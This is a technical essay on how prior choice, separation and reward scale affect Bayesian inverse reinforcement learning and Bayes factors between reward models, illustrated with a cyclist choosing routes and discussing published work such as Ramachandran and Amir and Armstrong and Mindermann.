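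A learner can remove a flat direction by fixing one of the rewards along it, such as by setting the main road's reward to zero, and putting the prior on the remaining rewards. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, similarly treats two priors as equivalent if they give the same distribution to the differences between the options. If two reward models have the same flat directions and we cut both priors off in the same way, the infinite lengths cancel, as they do for any shared parameter. They do not cancel between a model with one reward per state and a model with one per state and action, because the second has more flat directions.

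### Scaling the rewards up

Suppose the learner has removed every flat direction and d reward parameters remain. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number r leaves the optimal policy unchanged and multiplies every Q-value by r.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* treats multiplying rewards by a positive factor as only a change of "units", so that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states describe the same preferences. This is right only for someone who never makes a mistake. Given a single choice between neighbouring states on the list, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the better one 73% of the time under the first set of rewards and 58% under the second.

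We can describe any reward vector by a direction u, which is a vector of length one, and a distance r from zero. Suppose she chose action a in state s and could have chosen a′. The margin of her choice over a′ is Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), computed with the rewards u. At distance r the margin is r times as large, and the probability of her choice is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β r × margin)),

where the sum runs over the alternatives. If all the margins are positive, the sum vanishes as r grows and the probability tends to 1. If one of them is negative, the sum explodes and the probability falls to zero exponentially fast. Going outwards from zero, the softmax thus turns into strict optimality, as it does when β goes to infinity.

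Her choices are separable if some direction u gives every one of them a positive margin over every alternative. The integral of the likelihood is then infinite. Q-values change continuously with the rewards, so directions close enough to u also give only positive margins, and together they form a cone with its tip at zero. Anywhere in the cone, each of her choices was the best of at most m available actions, so it had a probability of at least 1/m. The likelihood of N choices is therefore at least 1/mᴺ throughout the cone, and because the cone has infinite volume, the integral is infinite. The likelihood approaches 1 as the rewards move away from zero in any fixed direction inside the cone.

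Now suppose that every direction makes at least one observed choice strictly worse than some alternative. For each direction, take the largest shortfall among her choices. This number is positive and varies continuously, and the directions form a sphere, which is closed and bounded, so over all directions it has a smallest value c greater than zero. At distance r, the likelihood is then at most exp(−βcr), whichever way we go. The surface of a sphere of radius r grows only like rᵈ⁻¹, which is too slow to make up for the exponential, and the area is at most

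A × (d − 1)! / (βc)ᵈ,

where A is the surface area of the unit sphere. The posterior under a flat prior is then proper.

Some records fall between these cases. Suppose that every morning the cyclist could also ride into the canal, and that over ten mornings she takes the path nine times, the road once and the water never. Her record bounds the difference between the path and the road from both sides, but it doesn't limit how much worse the water could be. If we start from any plausible rewards and keep lowering the water's reward, the likelihood never falls. The area under the likelihood is therefore infinite, even though no direction in reward space makes all ten choices strictly best.

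The same holds for any direction that never makes an observed choice strictly worse than an alternative. A small change in the rewards changes each Q-value by at most a fixed multiple of that change, so the likelihood stays above some positive constant inside an infinitely long tube around the direction. A flat prior therefore gives a proper posterior if and only if every direction makes some observed choice strictly worse than an alternative.

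Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) meet a similar difficulty in *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem*, where an agent learns Q-values from the rewards it receives. To make sampling easier, they replace an exact constraint on the Q-values with an approximate one. The likelihood then stretches along half-lines, which can dominate the posterior, and more so as the prior widens. Their prior is Gaussian, so the posterior stays proper, but much of it can still fall on decision rules that may never reach the goal.

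### Separation and Ford's condition

Statisticians call this problem separation. A. Albert and J. A. Anderson defined it in 1984 for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) illustrates it with an infection. If everyone infected in a sample is older than 25 and everyone uninfected is younger, age separates the two groups completely. Doubling any weights that separate the groups then improves the fit, so no finite weights maximise the likelihood. If two people are exactly 25 and only one is infected, the separation is "quasicomplete", and there is still no best fit.

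When a person makes one-off choices between two options, a reward learner that gives weights to features is doing logistic regression. The predictors are the differences between the two options' features, and the regression weights are the reward weights. A record of such choices is separable exactly when the data show complete separation. The rider who never enters the water is an example of quasicomplete separation, with three options instead of two.

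Ghosh and colleagues warn that separation is not rare and could become more common as analysts use many predictors on samples of modest size. Reward learning can have the same problem. If the feature differences of ten choices are linearly independent, which is possible with as few as ten features, we can solve ten linear equations for reward weights that give every choice a margin of exactly 1. These weights make all ten choices strictly optimal, and they exist even if the person chose by tossing a coin.

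Speckman, Lee and Sun (2009), in *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors*, generalise Albert and Anderson's conditions to choices among many options. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite maximum likelihood estimate and for a proper posterior under a wide class of bounded improper priors. Their models cover one-off choices. When choices span several steps, the Q-values are no longer linear in the rewards, because the best continuation can change with the rewards. The scaling argument still works, since it requires only that Q-values are continuous and grow in proportion to the rewards.

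*Posteriors with unbounded parameters*, a page in the guide to the Bayesian sampling program Stan, describes a proper prior as the usual solution. Someone who keeps the flat prior should check for separation before sampling, because a sampler can produce reasonable-looking numbers even when the posterior does not exist.

It is easy to check whether the posterior is proper in the Bradley–Terry model, where each option has its own reward. Whelan notes that a flat prior gives a proper posterior under the same condition that L. R. Ford found in 1957 for a best fit to exist. Ford's condition is that someone has chosen a member of each group over a member of the other at least once, however we split the options into two groups.

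This follows from the scaling argument. For any direction that does not change all rewards equally, we can split the options into those with the highest reward in that direction and the rest. If Ford's condition holds, the person at some point chose one of the rest over one of the highest, and moving in this direction makes that choice strictly less likely. If the condition fails, the person has never chosen an option outside some group over one inside it. Raising the rewards of the whole group equally then never makes an observed choice less likely, so the area under the likelihood is infinite.

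Inconsistent choices therefore help make the posterior proper. Suppose the cyclist also has a route through the park, and we observe three choices: canal over road, road over park, and park over canal. These choices form a cycle, so they satisfy Ford's condition. If we fix one reward at zero and integrate the likelihood over the other two, the integral is π²/4, or about 2.5. If her last choice had been canal over park, her choices would have been consistent and the integral would have been infinite.

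### Evidence under a cut-off flat prior

Suppose we restrict the flat prior to a ball of radius B around zero in d dimensions. How the evidence changes as B grows depends on whether the choices are separable.

We can find the limit for separable choices by rescaling the ball to radius 1, so that a point v in it stands for the rewards Bv and the likelihood changes with B. As B grows, the likelihood at v tends to 1 if v lies in the cone of rewards that make every choice strictly best, and to 0 if v makes any choice strictly worse than an alternative. Exact ties take up no volume unless two actions lead to the same outcomes. The likelihood never exceeds 1, so the limit of the averages is the average of the limits. The evidence therefore tends to the fraction of directions that make every choice strictly best.

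When the area S is finite, the evidence is again close to S divided by the volume of the ball, so it falls as B⁻ᵈ. Bartlett's paradox therefore recurs when two such models with different numbers of parameters use the same B. If one has three parameters and the other has five, raising B from 10 to 100 multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of the smaller model by 100.

The exponent counts only the dimensions that the choices pin down. Averaging over a flat direction leaves the rate unchanged, so the evidence for the transition-based model with 1,024 parameters falls by at most a factor of B⁴⁸. For the cyclist who never rides into the water, there are two reward differences to estimate, path minus road and path minus water. Her likelihood has a ridge of length B along which the water's reward keeps falling, and a slice across the ridge has area 1/9. The evidence is therefore about (B/9)/(πB²)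 = 1/(9πB), so the second parameter reduces it by a constant factor but not by another power of B.

With separable choices, a model still pays for extra parameters, but in a way that does not depend on B. Take ten choices between two options, each between a different pair of routes, and a reward model with d features. Each choice cuts the space of weights in two along a plane through zero. If the planes have no special alignment, they divide the space into

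2 × [1 + 9 + 36 + …]

cones, where the bracket holds the first d binomial coefficients of 9. Each cone belongs to one record that the model can separate. The cones fill the space, so on average each takes up one divided by their number. If all the weights are zero, the person chooses at random and every record has probability 1/1,024. The table compares the two for very large B.

| Features d | Records the model can separate | Average Bayes factor against zero weights |
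|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 512 |
| 2 | 20 | 51 |
| 3 | 92 | 11 |
| 5 | 512 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

A model with one feature can separate only two of the 1,024 possible records, so when one of them occurs, it counts strongly in the model's favour. A model with ten features can separate any record, and on average this does not count in its favour. This penalty on flexible models seems reasonable, and it comes from the geometry of the choices, not from a guess about how large rewards can be.

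The fraction does depend on the shape of the region that the prior covers. Suppose the cyclist chooses canal over road, road over park and canal over park, once each. A flat prior on a ball or a cube of the three rewards gives the six possible orders of preference equal probability, so the evidence tends to 1/6. If the prior is instead flat on a disc, with canal minus road on one axis and road minus park on the other, her choices correspond to the quarter where both differences are positive, and the evidence tends to 1/4. Random choice gives 1/8, so the Bayes factor is 1.33 with the first prior and 2 with the second, and neither figure depends on B.

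Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study the same fractions for a different purpose, which is to average over all the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. They write that the constant prior "is improper and cannot be used", because the set of such rewards is unbounded. With a flat prior on a cube, the volume of the rewards that make a policy optimal acts as the probability that an expert would demonstrate that policy. They prove that this volume can differ between policies, and they regard the difference as a bias because they assume no knowledge about the expert. They therefore replace the cube with a region that gives every deterministic policy the same volume.

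Equal volumes are a disadvantage for model comparison. Suppose the learner sees one choice in each of n states with m actions. There are mⁿ deterministic policies, so each has a share of 1/mⁿ, and as we scale up the region, the evidence for any record tends to 1/mⁿ, the same probability that random choice gives it. The Bayes factor therefore tends to 1 whatever the person does, and the learner needs repeated choices in the same state before it can distinguish purposeful choices from random ones. Treating policies equally is sensible for Lazzati and Metelli's task, but a learner meant to find out whether someone has preferences at all may do better with the bias.

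### Ten mornings at the junction

The cyclist's choice between the canal path and the main road is the simplest case, with a single parameter θ and β = 1. We compare a model in which she is indifferent, θ = 0, with a model in which θ is uniform on [−B, B]. Indifference gives each of her records a probability of 1/1,024. For the other model we need the area under the likelihood of a record with a mornings on the canal path and b on the main road. Substituting p = σ(θ), the probability that she takes the canal path, gives dp = p(1 − p) dθ, and the area over the whole line is

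∫ σ(θ)ᵃ (1 − σ(θ))ᵇ dθ = ∫ pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ dp = Beta(a, b).

The Beta function equals (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)! when a and b are both at least 1. For two options, this requirement is Ford's condition that she must have taken each route at least once. For a 9–1 split, the area is 8!/9! = 1/9. For a 10–0 split, the integral diverges, but between −B and B it is close to B − 2.83 when B is large, where 2.83 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9.

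Dividing by 2B gives the evidence, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives the Bayes factor in favour of free θ. The last column of the table gives the prior probability of a unanimous record, either 10–0 or 0–10.

| Prior width B | Bayes factor, 9–1 | Bayes factor, 10–0 | Prior probability of a unanimous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.7 | 229 | 45% |
| 50 | 1.14 | 483 | 94% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 509 | 99.4% |
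| Limit | 0 | 512 | 100% |

For the 9–1 record, the Bayes factor peaks at about 12.5, near B = 3.4, and drops below 1 at B ≈ 57. At B = 500 the learner favours indifference by about nine to one, even though an indifferent cyclist would take the canal path nine or more times out of ten only about 1% of the time. The 10–0 record has no such reversal. One of the two possible directions of preference explains it, so as B grows its evidence tends to 1/2 and its Bayes factor to 512. From B = 50 onwards, the choice of B changes the result by at most 6%.

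The 10–0 record, which gives the improper posterior, is therefore the one for which B hardly matters to the comparison. B does matter when estimating θ from that record, because the posterior is nearly flat from about 3 up to B, so any average of θ rises with the cut-off. With the 9–1 record, the posterior for θ barely depends on B when B is large.

A cyclist with strong preferences is more likely to leave a separable record. If θ = 2, the chance that she takes the canal path on all ten of ten mornings is 28%. If θ = 5, it is 94%, and she takes the main road only about once every 150 mornings on average. More observations eventually break the separation, but for choices that matter a lot to someone, this may take longer than anyone is willing to observe.

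The same change of variables shows what a flat prior on θ implies about her behaviour. A density of 1 on θ is a density of 1/(p(1 − p)) on p, which rises without limit near p = 0 and p = 1. Statisticians call this Haldane's prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed it in 1932. Whelan lists its attractions for rating sports teams: it stays the same if two teams swap names or if winning and losing change places, and removing a team does not affect the prior on the rest. He says it corresponds to "total ignorance".

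The last column of the table makes that description hard to accept for a cut-off version. At B = 500, the learner is 99.4% sure, before seeing any choices, that the cyclist will take the same route on all ten mornings. Her one morning on the main road contradicts this prediction, so the marginal likelihood of the 9–1 record is very small. A learner with no idea what she prefers might reasonably think 10–0 and 0–10 equally likely, but it has no reason to nearly rule out every record in between.

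The limit of 512 depends on cutting the prior off symmetrically. If we let θ run from −B to 3B, three quarters of the range explains the 10–0 record, and the limit becomes 768. Whelan finds the same dependence when he approaches Haldane's prior through a family of proper priors on p with two shape parameters. The probability of a unanimous record in the limit depends on the order in which the two parameters go to zero.

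Separable choices make the prior width safe to ignore only if they are separable under both models. Under the speed-only model, θ = −2w is never positive, so the 10–0 record is not separable. Let w be uniform from 0 to B and compare this model with the one in which θ is uniform on [−B, B]. As B grows, the evidence for the speed-only model falls as 1/B, while the evidence for free θ settles at 1/2. The Bayes factor in favour of free θ is about 12,000 at B = 5, 260,000 at B = 50 and 2.8 million at B = 500. For the 9–1 record, the area under the likelihood is finite in both models and both have one parameter, so the Bayes factor settles at 512. The 10–0 record was insensitive to B in the comparison with indifference, but here it is the sensitive one, and widening both priors makes it favour the more flexible model.

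## Bounded and other proper priors, and what could justify their scale

Any prior with a finite integral gives a reward model a well-defined evidence. One such prior is a flat one cut off at some largest reward, Rmax. Gaussian, Laplacian and logistic priors need no hard limit, because their density falls off smoothly on both sides of zero. All four require choosing a width.

We can write each of these priors as h(θ/s)/s, where h is the shape of the prior and s is its scale. When s is large, the prior is nearly constant over the values of θ that fit the choices. If the area S under the likelihood is finite, the evidence is then about h(0) × S/s, so the shape matters only through its height at zero, which is 1/2 for the cut-off flat prior and the Laplacian, 0.40 for the Gaussian and 1/4 for the logistic. With the cyclist's 9–1 record, the logistic prior favours indifference over a free θ once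 s exceeds about 28, and the other three do so at thresholds between 45 and 57. At large scales, changing the shape changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 2 at most, while raising s from 100 to 10,000 changes it by a factor of 100.

The shapes differ more in what they allow far from zero. A cap limits the estimate of θ however long the record is. A Gaussian prior allows any θ, but its log density falls with the square of θ, so it gives very strong preferences very little prior probability. The log density of a Laplacian or logistic prior eventually falls only in proportion to θ. These differences matter most when the choices are separable, because the likelihood then levels off far from zero and the prior determines the tail of the posterior.

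Older methods without an explicit prior still need a scale. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when an expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 algorithm finds the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. The algorithm penalises large rewards, and its user sets the strength of the penalty, which plays the same role as the scale of the Laplacian.

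### The cap in the 2007 sampling theorem

The best-known bounded prior in this field is uniform, with each reward between −Rmax and Rmax. A convergence theorem uses this prior for PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, which moves over a grid of reward vectors and updates the optimal policy as it goes. In an environment with N states, if Rmax is O(1/N), meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/N as N grows, the sampler gets within an error ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

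The proof needs the cap because their log posterior is not concave. (A concave function has no separate peaks for a sampler to get stuck on.) The best policy changes as the rewards change, and each change bends the sum of Q-values the wrong way. The number of steps grows like exp(2b), where b bounds the departure from concavity:

b = 2βN Rmax/(1 − γ).

When Rmax is proportional to 1/N, the N cancels out of b, so exp(2b) is a constant in the proof.

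A constant can still be very large. With N = 100, Rmax = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, b is 20 and exp(2b) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem shows how the running time grows with N, but gives no useful limit on the running time itself. The proof also assumes that the record holds N choices when it bounds the sum of Q-values, so a longer record needs a lower cap.

With the same numbers, Rmax/(1 − γ) is 0.1, so every Q-value lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Two Q-values differ by at most 0.2, and the odds between two actions never exceed exp(0.2), or about 1.22 to 1. However much this person prefers one of two actions, they take it at most 55% of the time. We would need about 400 choices to expect a 55% rate to be two standard errors from 50%. If θ is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, the cyclist's 10–0 record gives a Bayes factor of only 1.15 over indifference, compared with 229 when θ can range up to 5. In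 an environment with 1,000 states and Rmax = 0.001, the odds never exceed 1.02 to 1.

Ramachandran and Amir write that the cap is "not really a restriction", because we can multiply the average reward by a constant after computing it without changing the optimal policy. This is true for planning. But the average comes from a posterior computed as if every observed choice were almost random, and scaling the average up afterwards does not recover the information lost this way.

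We could instead raise β as we lower Rmax to keep choices decisive, but we would lose the guarantee, because b depends only on the product of β and Rmax. A person with β = 1,000 and Rmax = 0.01 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and Rmax = 10, and b is 20,000 in both cases. For a fixed β, the cap is a real restriction, and it limits the theorem to people whose choices are close to random.

There is some evidence that the original method performs poorly in practice. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, compared it with their own method on randomly generated environments and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. On average, the original method did not improve on the simulated agent whose behaviour it learned from. They blame its "very restrictive prior", but did not test this by changing the prior alone. The original method also uses the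 truncated likelihood, which they call ad hoc and probably the method's weakest point, so either could explain the result.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a uniform prior from 0 to 1 for each reward and an exponential prior with mean 1 for β. For a one-off choice, this gives βθ a standard deviation of 0.58, so the prior that did well was narrow too. It had an advantage because the simulated rewards came from the same family of distributions.

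### Reading a scale through the choices it predicts

Many people could guess how often someone like the cyclist would take the worse of two routes, though few have an opinion about the standard deviation of a reward. We can convert one into the other. With β = 1, a person takes the better option more than 99% of the time when θ is above ln 99, about 4.6, or below −4.6. If θ has a normal prior with standard deviation 10, about 65% of comparisons are that predictable. With standard deviation 1.5, about 0.2% are.

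For several priors, the table shows this share and the prior probability that ten choices are unanimous. The last two columns give the Bayes factors in favour of a free θ over indifference for the two records.

| Prior on θ | Comparisons over 99% certain | Unanimous records | Bayes factor, 9–1 | Bayes factor, 10–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, s = 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Normal, s = 1.5 | 0.2% | 14% | 9.3 | 71 |
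| Logistic, s = 1 | 2% | 18% | 9.3 | 93 |
| Normal, s = 3 | 13% | 39% | 10.0 | 199 |
| Normal, s = 10 | 65% | 78% | 4.3 | 399 |
| Normal, s = 100 | 96% | 98% | 0.45 | 500 |

The logistic prior with s = 1 makes every probability from 0 to 1 of taking the canal path equally likely in advance. Its standard deviation is 1.8, and its row looks much like that of a normal prior of similar width.

A prior standard deviation of 10 seems far too large for everyday choices between routes, since people would then hardly ever vary their choice. It may be too small for the choice between riding along the canal and riding into it. Whether a scale is plausible therefore depends on the options being compared. A heavy-tailed prior might work better if a single prior has to cover both kinds of choice, since it makes most differences small and a few enormous.

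The same check works on published priors. In their work on sampling Q-values, Bajgar and colleagues test their method on a grid of nine squares, where the goal is worth 10 and a dangerous square −30. Their prior gives each reward an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and their default β is 3. If the agent had a one-off choice between two squares, βθ would have a standard deviation of about 42, and in 91% of draws from the prior the agent would choose one of the squares with probability above 99%.

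That would be a serious objection to using the same prior in a Bayes factor, but not to their experiment, where they know the rough size of the rewards they estimate and the posterior mostly settles around the true values. In the same paper, the prior for three control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, has a scale of 1.

Newman (2022), in *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons*, derives the logistic prior from choice probabilities directly. He ranks animals and people by who dominates whom, using the Bradley–Terry model. With a flat prior on the scores, any animal that wins every encounter gets an infinite score, and we cannot tell two such animals apart. He therefore assumes that the probability of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The score s of each animal then has the density

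1 / ((1 + eˢ)(1 + e⁻ˢ)),

which is the standard logistic distribution.

For reward learning, this derivation has the advantage that nobody has to pick a unit of reward, because a prior on choice probabilities fixes the scale of βθ, the only quantity that affects one-off choices. But the resulting prior depends on which probability we take to be uniform. If each of two options has Newman's prior, the difference between them has a wider distribution than a standard logistic, and in about 7% of comparisons one option is chosen with more than 99% probability. If we instead make the probability of choosing one over the other uniform, the share is 2%.

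### Four requirements for a Bradley–Terry prior

Another approach is to list the properties a prior should have and see which priors have them. Whelan does this for rating sports teams. Three of his four requirements are properties he likes in the flat prior: it stays the same if two teams are swapped, it stays the same if winning and losing are swapped, and removing a team doesn't change the prior for the rest. The fourth is that the prior must integrate to a finite total, which the flat prior does not.

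For the cyclist, the requirement about deleting teams means that adding a park route she never rides must not change the prior on her preference between the canal and the road. Several well-known priors violate this requirement.

| Prior | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|
| Flat on all rewards | Finite total |
| Maximum entropy, starting from uniform pairwise probabilities | Deleting an option |
| Jeffreys prior | Deleting an option |
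| Dirichlet on the exponentials of the rewards | Swapping winning and losing |
| Independent, identical Gaussians centred on zero | None |
| Independent, identical type III generalised logistics | None |

The maximum-entropy prior belongs to a family of priors that keep the same mathematical form when we add data. Whelan shows that every proper member of this family that treats teams and results symmetrically fails in the same way. Adding a third team that plays no games raises the prior probability that the first two teams split a pair of games.

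The type III generalised logistic distribution has a density proportional to

1 / ((1 + e^λ)(1 + e^−λ))^η,

where λ is the reward of an option and η is a positive number. Multiplying the likelihood by this density has the same effect as adding imaginary games to the record: η wins and η losses for each team against an opponent whose reward is zero. Newman's prior is the case η = 1. Whelan notes that a rating system for American college hockey used η = 1/2, while η = 0 brings back the flat prior. Half a win and half a loss may sound cautious, but with η = 1/2, about 27% of comparisons between two options are more than 99% certain.

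The four requirements together constrain the prior's shape considerably but leave its scale free. The scale is set by one number, which is η for the logistic family and the standard deviation for the Gaussian. Giving every pair of Gaussian rewards the same correlation ρ doesn't add a second free number, because choices depend only on the differences between rewards, and these have the same prior as under independent Gaussians with 1 − ρ times the variance.

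They also suit sport better than they suit human values. Whelan wants to rate teams fairly, and it would be unfair to start one team ahead of another. That reason doesn't apply to a learner comparing a path with canal water. If the learner already has information that people dislike falling into canals, a prior that stays the same when the path and the water are swapped leaves out that information.

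### Domain knowledge

Ramachandran and Amir's experiment with adventure games shows what domain knowledge can contribute. An agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts recording where the agent is, whether it has the key, whether a door is locked and so on. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Neighbours tend to have related rewards because most facts usually make no difference. For example, once the agent has picked up the treasure chest, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

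The Ising prior expresses this as

P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J controls how strongly neighbours are related, and H shifts all rewards up or down. They generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors in environments of 10 to 1,000 states. The rewards inferred with the Ising prior were significantly closer to the true ones.

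The result is evidence that correct knowledge about the pattern of rewards improves estimates of them, but it has little bearing on scale. In physics, each R(s) is either +1 or −1, so the total Z is finite. If R(s) can be any real number, Z is infinite for every choice of J and H, because the exponential grows without limit in some directions. The prior is proper only if the rewards are bounded, so it needs an Rmax, like the uniform prior. With the prior as written, J must also be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards, since a positive J favours opposite signs.

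Knowledge about scale would have to come from another source, which might be how often people make mistakes when nobody disputes which option is better. If commuters all want to take a certain turning but miss it about once in 100 times, then βθ for that turning is about 4.6, and we can judge other preferences against it. This works only if such slips have the same cause as the variation in harder choices, as the Boltzmann model assumes.

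### Learning the scale from other people

If we have records from many people, we can use a hierarchical model to estimate the scale instead of choosing it. In such a model, each person's rewards come from a shared distribution with unknown parameters (here the scale s), and a hyperprior describes what we believe about those parameters in advance. Whelan also points to a hierarchical method for estimating the one parameter that his requirements leave free.

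A small amount of data can narrow the scale down a lot. Suppose 20 commuters each make ten choices between their own pair of routes, and three of them choose the same route all ten times. A normal prior with s = 1.5 predicts that 14% of commuters will do this, and one with s = 10 predicts 78%. Three out of 20 therefore favours the smaller scale by about 60 million to one. No single commuter's record could provide such strong evidence, because each is based on only one draw from the shared distribution.

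*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) built such a model for sequences of actions. Each demonstration has its own reward function, since it may come from a different person or from one person doing a different task. The rewards in each function are non-negative and add up to 1, which separates them from the inverse temperature. The inverse temperature has a gamma distribution, whose parameters the model also learns.

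In one experiment, an agent moved along a chain of states, and the learner had ten demonstrations. The model's advantage over a learner that only imitated the demonstrations grew as the number of different tasks rose from one to ten. Another experiment used 20 tasks in random environments, with one 50-step demonstration for each. The hierarchical model did clearly better than a flat model, which assumed a single reward function for all the demonstrations. Its advantage grew as tasks were added, while the flat model got slowly worse. In both experiments, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew the rewards from the kind of distribution their model assumes, so the results are weaker evidence about people whose tastes follow some other pattern.

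Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf offer a second model in the same paper because they find the softmax rule "awkward and hard to justify". Instead of a prior on β, we specify how likely it is that the person's policy falls short of the best one by less than ε, for every ε. For each policy and each ε, the learner spreads its belief over all the reward functions under which the policy is within ε of the best, in proportion to some weighting λ. The paper describes λ as an unnormalised prior, and any constant factor in λ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

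This does not fix the flat prior on unbounded rewards, because under a flat λ the reward functions that make a policy optimal have infinite total weight, so the division fails. Their guarantee for this model assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

Hierarchical models also need a carefully chosen hyperprior. Suppose we give s in the commuter example a flat density over all positive values. When s is large, the evidence from a commuter who took both routes falls as 1/s, while the evidence from one who always took the same route levels off. The posterior for s is therefore proper only if at least two commuters took both routes. A density of 1/s, another common choice for a scale, always makes the posterior improper here. As s goes to zero, everyone becomes indifferent and the evidence approaches a positive constant, but 1/s has infinite mass near zero. The hyperprior must also be proper for a Bayes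 factor to exist between this model and one in which everyone is indifferent, because the second model has no s.

The estimate of s helps with the cyclist only if her preference is like a draw from the distribution that produced the commuters' preferences. Data on 20 people choosing between roads may help predict which road a 21st would choose, but may be of very little use in estimating how much any of them would dislike having to swim in the canal.

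### Simplicity

A learner without comparable people to learn from might use a simplicity prior, a form of Occam's razor that halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its shortest description. With a suitable code, the weights of all describable reward functions have a finite sum, however large the rewards, so the prior seems to need no Rmax.

A prior based on description length needs a language in which to write the descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large. If a change of language shortens one hypothesis by 20 bits relative to another, the prior odds between them change by a factor of about a million. The choice of language therefore affects the prior odds, as the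 choice of constants does with an improper prior.

Their main argument would apply even if everyone agreed on a language. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. We observe only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So if we allow every planner, we can learn nothing about rewards from behaviour. Whatever policy a machine then follows on the person's behalf, there is a reward function for which the policy's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

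One might expect simplicity to rule out the silly combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours them. Suppose the cyclist always takes the canal path. Three explanations are especially short:

- She takes the canal path whatever she wants, and she wants nothing.
- She always does what is immediately most rewarding, and the reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
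- She always does what is immediately least rewarding, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

A short program can build each of these explanations from a full description of her behaviour. Another short program can recover her behaviour from any correct explanation by applying the planner to the rewards. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, and these three are only slightly longer than that, so they are among the simplest available.

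The explanation we want would have to separate her values from her biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be much longer. In an anchoring experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to specify the size of every such effect. It would also have to settle questions that people disagree about, since American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

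They acknowledge that this second half of the argument is a conjecture. The evidence shows that a realistic account of a person is complicated, but the person's behaviour is complicated too. Nobody has shown whether the shortest program that reproduces everything the cyclist does represents what she wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it. If it does, the realistic account would be among the shortest, and the three silly ones would have to contain it and add something.

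Another part of their argument does not depend on the conjecture. Given any planner and reward function, we can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses the signs back before acting. The behaviour is identical and the description is only slightly longer, so simplicity can't do much to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

One objection is that the same trick works on any scientific theory, yet Occam's razor survives in physics. The extra step adds a few bits, and at ten bits the original is already favoured by about 1,000 to 1. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, replies to this kind of objection. If two theories of gravity make identical predictions, no data will change the odds between them, but the odds don't matter in practice because we can use either theory. The odds do matter for preferences because,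 as *preferences as an instinctive stance* explains, we ascribe preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict them better.

The reply seems right about what is at stake. A prior probability of one in 1,000 that the cyclist hates everything she appears to like is small, but no amount of observation would change it.

Ordinary Bayesian IRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner as a Boltzmann-rational chooser with a positive β. For one-off choices, reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged, and so does halving β and doubling the rewards. The choices therefore can't determine the sign or scale of the rewards without an assumption about β. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and regard rescaling as harmless because it preserves the order of preferences. Rescaling is harmless in their setting, where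 planners make no random errors, but not for a Bayes factor under the Boltzmann model.

They call assumptions of this kind normative because observation alone cannot supply them, but they are not pessimistic about finding some. People constantly judge what others want and where others are irrational, and these judgments often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. A modest set might be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

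*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that a small error in the assumed model of how a person plans can cause a large error in the inferred rewards, but the proof relies on a model constructed to be as misleading as possible. Under mild assumptions about real behaviour, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the planner from data, using simulated people with five kinds of bias. It notes that a learner that wrongly assumes an optimal person can still find the best location, as long as the person gets there eventually. Both papers suggest that a slightly wrong planner is often good enough for estimating rewards, but we still need a scale to compare reward models.

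### Reporting a sensitivity analysis

Domain knowledge and data on other people can narrow the prior's scale to a plausible range, but seldom to a single value. Anyone who reports a Bayes factor between reward models should therefore show how it changes across that range. They should settle the range before looking at the observed choices, because otherwise they could easily pick a scale that gives the answer they prefer.

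The report should state the prior's scale in terms of βθ, because a reader who does not know β can't interpret "a standard deviation of 10". It should also translate the scale into predicted choices that a reader can disagree with, such as "65% of comparisons are more than 99% certain".

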